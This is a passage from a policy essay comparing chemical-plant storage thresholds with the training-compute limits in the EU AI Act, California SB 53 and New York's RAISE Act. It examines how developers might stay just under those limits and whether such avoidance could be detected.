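The plant would have been well below the lower-tier threshold. But if the fertilizer had failed the test, the threshold would have been 10 tonnes, and the building would have held more than five times that. A European inspector would therefore have needed to know the fertilizer's quality as well as its weight to decide whether the plant was covered.

It is unclear how many European operators keep their stocks just below the Seveso thresholds, or whether their sites have more accidents than similar ones just above. National Seveso registers have the same gap as EPA's because sites below the lower tier do not have to notify the authorities. The European Commission's accident database is also of limited help, because member states must report major accidents only at sites the directive covers. Where a country also licenses smaller sites, a researcher could use those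 licences to count sites on both sides of the limit and look for bunching.

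## Does the chemical record predict AI models built just under a compute limit?

Several recent AI laws set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, much as PSM and RMP set them by weight. Compute suits regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The same estimate lets a developer who wants to avoid the duties plan to stay below the limit, as the owner of a cold store can plan to stay below 10,000 pounds of ammonia.

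### The limits and who they apply to

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute limit of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

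A provider above the limit can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that safety measures have made the model harmless. EPA similarly refused to adjust chemical thresholds for safety devices. The Commission can also impose the full duties on a model below the limit by designating it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The nearest equivalent in chemical regulation is the general duty clauses, but they would never subject a cold store with 9,900 pounds of ammonia to the whole PSM programme.

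California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a compute limit of 10^26 FLOP, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The bill digest on CalMatters shows that only a "large frontier developer" has to write and publish a safety framework. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) defines this as a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

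New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same limit and revenue test, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version identified large developers by their spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment that replaced this test also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

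| Law | Limit (FLOP) | What else decides coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate models below the limit |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue |

### A smaller training run

The AI equivalent of leaving a tank partly empty is to train a smaller model, or to train it on less data. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is

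training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2 per cent over the EU limit. If the developer stops at 16 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4 per cent under the limit.

Stopping training early would barely affect the model, because its errors in predicting text fall smoothly and slowly as compute rises. If the error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, the shorter run would raise it by about 0.3 per cent. Crossing the limit would change the developer's duties far more than it would change the danger, as with the last hundred pounds of ammonia at a chemical site.

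But developers can't measure compute as precisely as operators can weigh ammonia. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider honestly judges accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9.6 × 10^24 could have used nearly 1.25 × 10^25 and still be within that margin. To keep the whole margin below the limit, it would have to report no more than about 7.7 × 10^24.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares two ways of estimating compute. One is the formula above. The other multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer could therefore get 8 × 10^24 from one method and 1.12 × 10^25 from the other. The Commission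 lets developers choose a method, so one that used only the method with the lower result might never learn that it could be over the limit.

The very thin margins that Desrosiers described at chemical sites make little sense for compute. If some developers avoid the limit, their models will probably be spread over a wide range below it.

A model's training compute also can only rise, whereas an operator with too much ammonia can use some up and leave RMP. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model, so every round of fine-tuning (further training to improve or specialize the model) adds to the total. A model released at 9.6 × 10^24 has room for only 4 × 10^23 more, and a developer that keeps improving a popular model could soon use that up.

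### Splitting compute between models and companies

OSHA counts connected vessels together, and the Commission similarly adds up the training compute of models that a developer merges. If two separately trained models took 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, a model that combines their parameters counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues suggested a more lenient rule for developers who build a larger model out of several existing ones and use only part of it for each calculation. Only the largest of the original models would count. They recognized that a developer might hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but saw no evidence that this would become common. Their remark concerns only this technique, not other ways of avoiding the limit. The Commission's guidelines count existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model, which seems to prevent developers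 from hiding compute this way.

A developer can also keep several models separate and combine their answers. Harned, in a law-firm article, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes an experiment in which six openly available models together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chat answers, although each had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The result is little evidence about the American limits, because GPT-4o was probably under 10^26 too. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that it took 3.8 × 10^25. But the experiment shows that separate models can sometimes do better together than a stronger model does alone. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of the models in such a group, because they expect the group to gain few abilities that its members lack.

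Splitting the work between companies may be easier. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another independently adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute. On this reading, neither company would have to notify the Commission.

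The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, so it could still hold the second company responsible if the model had changed significantly. The rule also doesn't help a developer that hires a contractor, because the Commission treats work done on the developer's behalf as the developer's own. OSHA similarly counts connected tanks together when a sister company runs half of them.

California's compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, the bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

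### What the count leaves out

The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments. These exclusions are unlikely to help developers avoid the limit, but the Commission's rules on synthetic data and distillation give them more opportunity to do so.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. The Commission counts the compute spent on generating it, including any samples the developer throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion. The generation takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU limit. If the developer makes the data public, that fifth no longer counts, although the new model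 learns the same things from it. Competitors could then use the data too, so few developers would publish it just to lower their compute count.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, even though much of the student's ability may come from that training. A student that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore below the limit even if its teacher took 5 × 10^25. OSHA, by contrast, counts the ammonia in a rail car connected to the customer's tank.

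The Commission's guidelines expressly exclude the training of parent models used in distillation, but lawyers have read this rule differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the original model's compute does count towards its smaller versions. That reading has some support, since the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, but the express exclusion seems clearer.

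Harned suggested that a company could keep a teacher model out of the European market and sell only the student there, but he thought this might fail because the Act can classify a model by its capabilities as well as its compute. The Commission has since said that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if a product for other people depends on that use. It is unclear whether using the teacher to train a student would qualify.

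New York's original text covered distilled models if the compute cost more than $5 million. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes that California's law has no such clause. The final New York law uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so the clause was apparently dropped. A company that distills its own teacher model is still a frontier developer if it trained the teacher above 10^26 FLOP, but a company that distills another company's model may not be.

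### When less compute is no safer

Removing ammonia from a site leaves less to leak, but getting the same abilities from less compute saves a developer money without making the model safer. The chemical equivalent would be replacing 10,000 pounds of one poison with 5,000 pounds of another that is twice as strong. Erben and colleagues expect compute limits to push developers towards efficient training methods, and warn that every definition of compute encourages designs that comply only on paper.

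Training becomes more efficient even without a limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. The EU adopted its limit in June 2024. If that rate had held for the 28 months to October 2026, the same compute would go

2^(28/9) ≈ 8.6

times as far. A model just under the EU limit would then be about as capable as one trained with 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the methods of 2024. A pound of ammonia, by contrast, is as dangerous now as it was when OSHA wrote PSM.

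The rate is an old estimate and may have changed. But a fixed limit probably leaves out models that are more capable each year, including some that nobody designed to avoid it. Erben and colleagues saw this as a reason to lower the limit over time. They also saw two reasons to raise it: society may learn to cope with a given level of ability, and regulators can assess only a limited number of models. On balance, they recommended raising the EU limit to 10^26.

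A little extra training can also make a large difference. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after further training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. Developers and users can improve results again by using more compute when the model answers a question, which does not count towards any training limit.

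There is still a good argument for the limits. With current methods, a developer that cuts training compute by 90 per cent usually ends up with a much weaker model. A company that would otherwise train at 10^26 FLOP would therefore give up much capability by staying under 10^25, but one planning a run at 1.02 × 10^25 would give up little.

### Would anyone have a reason to do it?

Companies competing to build the most capable models, like refineries, have needs far above any threshold. Smaller developers whose plans are close to the EU limit are the most likely to size a model to stay under it. Harned quotes an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost $7–10 million, and one of 10^26 cost $70–100 million. Computing has since become cheaper. A company spending $7 million on training might well give up a few per cent of its data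 to avoid a programme of evaluations and incident reports.

Sneeringer and Key found avoidance mainly among farms that were new to the business. A developer chooses a size for every new model, so it has more opportunities for avoidance than a farm or a cold store. But a developer slightly over the EU limit may be able to show that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. A cold store has no such option under PSM, so avoidance is more attractive to its operator.

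We can't tell from a model's size alone whether its developer was avoiding a rule. Small models cost less to run and answer faster, and even a leading developer may use less compute than before for commercial reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, argued in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because training a smaller model further gave better returns than another very large main run. California had not yet enacted its limit when OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

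It is unclear whether any developer has sized a model to stay below a legal limit. Harned's teacher and student are hypothetical, and Erben and colleagues describe ways to evade the rules but do not show that developers use them. A convincing case would need something like an internal plan that gave the limit as the reason for stopping a training run.

### Could a bunching test find them?

A bunching test, which looks for a pile-up just below a limit, needs accurate compute figures for many models, and developers publish too few. Erben and colleagues say that it is unusual for developers to report training compute, and that those who do often don't explain how they measured it. Researchers can estimate the missing figures, but two reasonable estimates for the same model may differ by a factor of two, so a model just below the EU limit could easily appear well above it.

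There are also few models to count. Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10^26. Suppose 60 models lay between 10^24 and 10^26, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only one or two would fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 by chance. Even four would be weak evidence that developers were deliberately staying under the limit, because the compute estimates are so uncertain.

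The EU's AI Office may eventually be able to collect compute figures from both sides of the limit, which EPA cannot do from its RMP register. Providers above the limit have to notify the Commission and state their compute to two significant figures. Many providers below it must also keep records of their training compute and hand them over on request. Open-source models below the limit would still be missing, because they are exempt from this duty.

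Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will have passed each limit by the end of 2028:

| Training compute | Median forecast | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning projected how much compute developers would use in total, then divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their counts include some models that the laws will not cover because they will never reach the European or American market. They also warned that their figures could be too high if the rules discourage companies from releasing models above a limit, but they did not estimate the size of that effect.

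If fewer models than forecast pass 10^25 FLOP, developers may be avoiding the limit, but slower growth in compute or a shift to smaller models could also explain the shortfall. The same ambiguity applied to EPA's forecast of RMP sites, and compute forecasts are at least as uncertain. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above the EU limit ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

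Developers would find it harder to stay just under a limit that moved with the largest training runs, because a developer starting a six-month run might not know where the limit would be when the run finished. Erben and colleagues saw this uncertainty as a drawback for honest developers too, and thought leading companies might time their announcements to influence the limit. Kumar and Manning estimate that one such limit, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

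### Larger gaps than a model just under the line

The rules missed the West plant because of an exemption, an unlisted chemical, a missing report and weak enforcement, not because its stock was below a threshold. Similar gaps in the AI laws could matter more than a few developers who trim their training runs to stay under a compute limit.

The revenue test in California and New York is rather like the retail exemption, because it depends on the company's business, not the hazard. Suppose a company with $400 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the limit. By Clark's estimate, this would cost $140–200 million, which investors might well provide. The company would not have to publish a safety framework, although a larger company would have to publish one for an identical model. Sparing smaller companies is a reasonable aim, but here it exempts a model trained with about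 twice the compute of one at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit.

The laws can also miss a hazard because of the type of model. All three cover general-purpose models, and the European Commission says that a model that only simulates physical systems, for example, is outside the rules. A specialized model for designing biological molecules could be outside them for the same reason. In that case, lowering the compute limit would not bring it under the law. Yet SB 53 counts helping someone make a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

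Erben and colleagues also worry about developers that should report but don't, either because they understate their compute or because they never declare a large training run. They suggest comparing different estimates for the same run, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The last check could also flag an honest developer that found a more efficient method or used distillation. Cloud companies could help verify training runs from their own records, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand those records.

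If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. Under the timetable in its guidelines, the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply.
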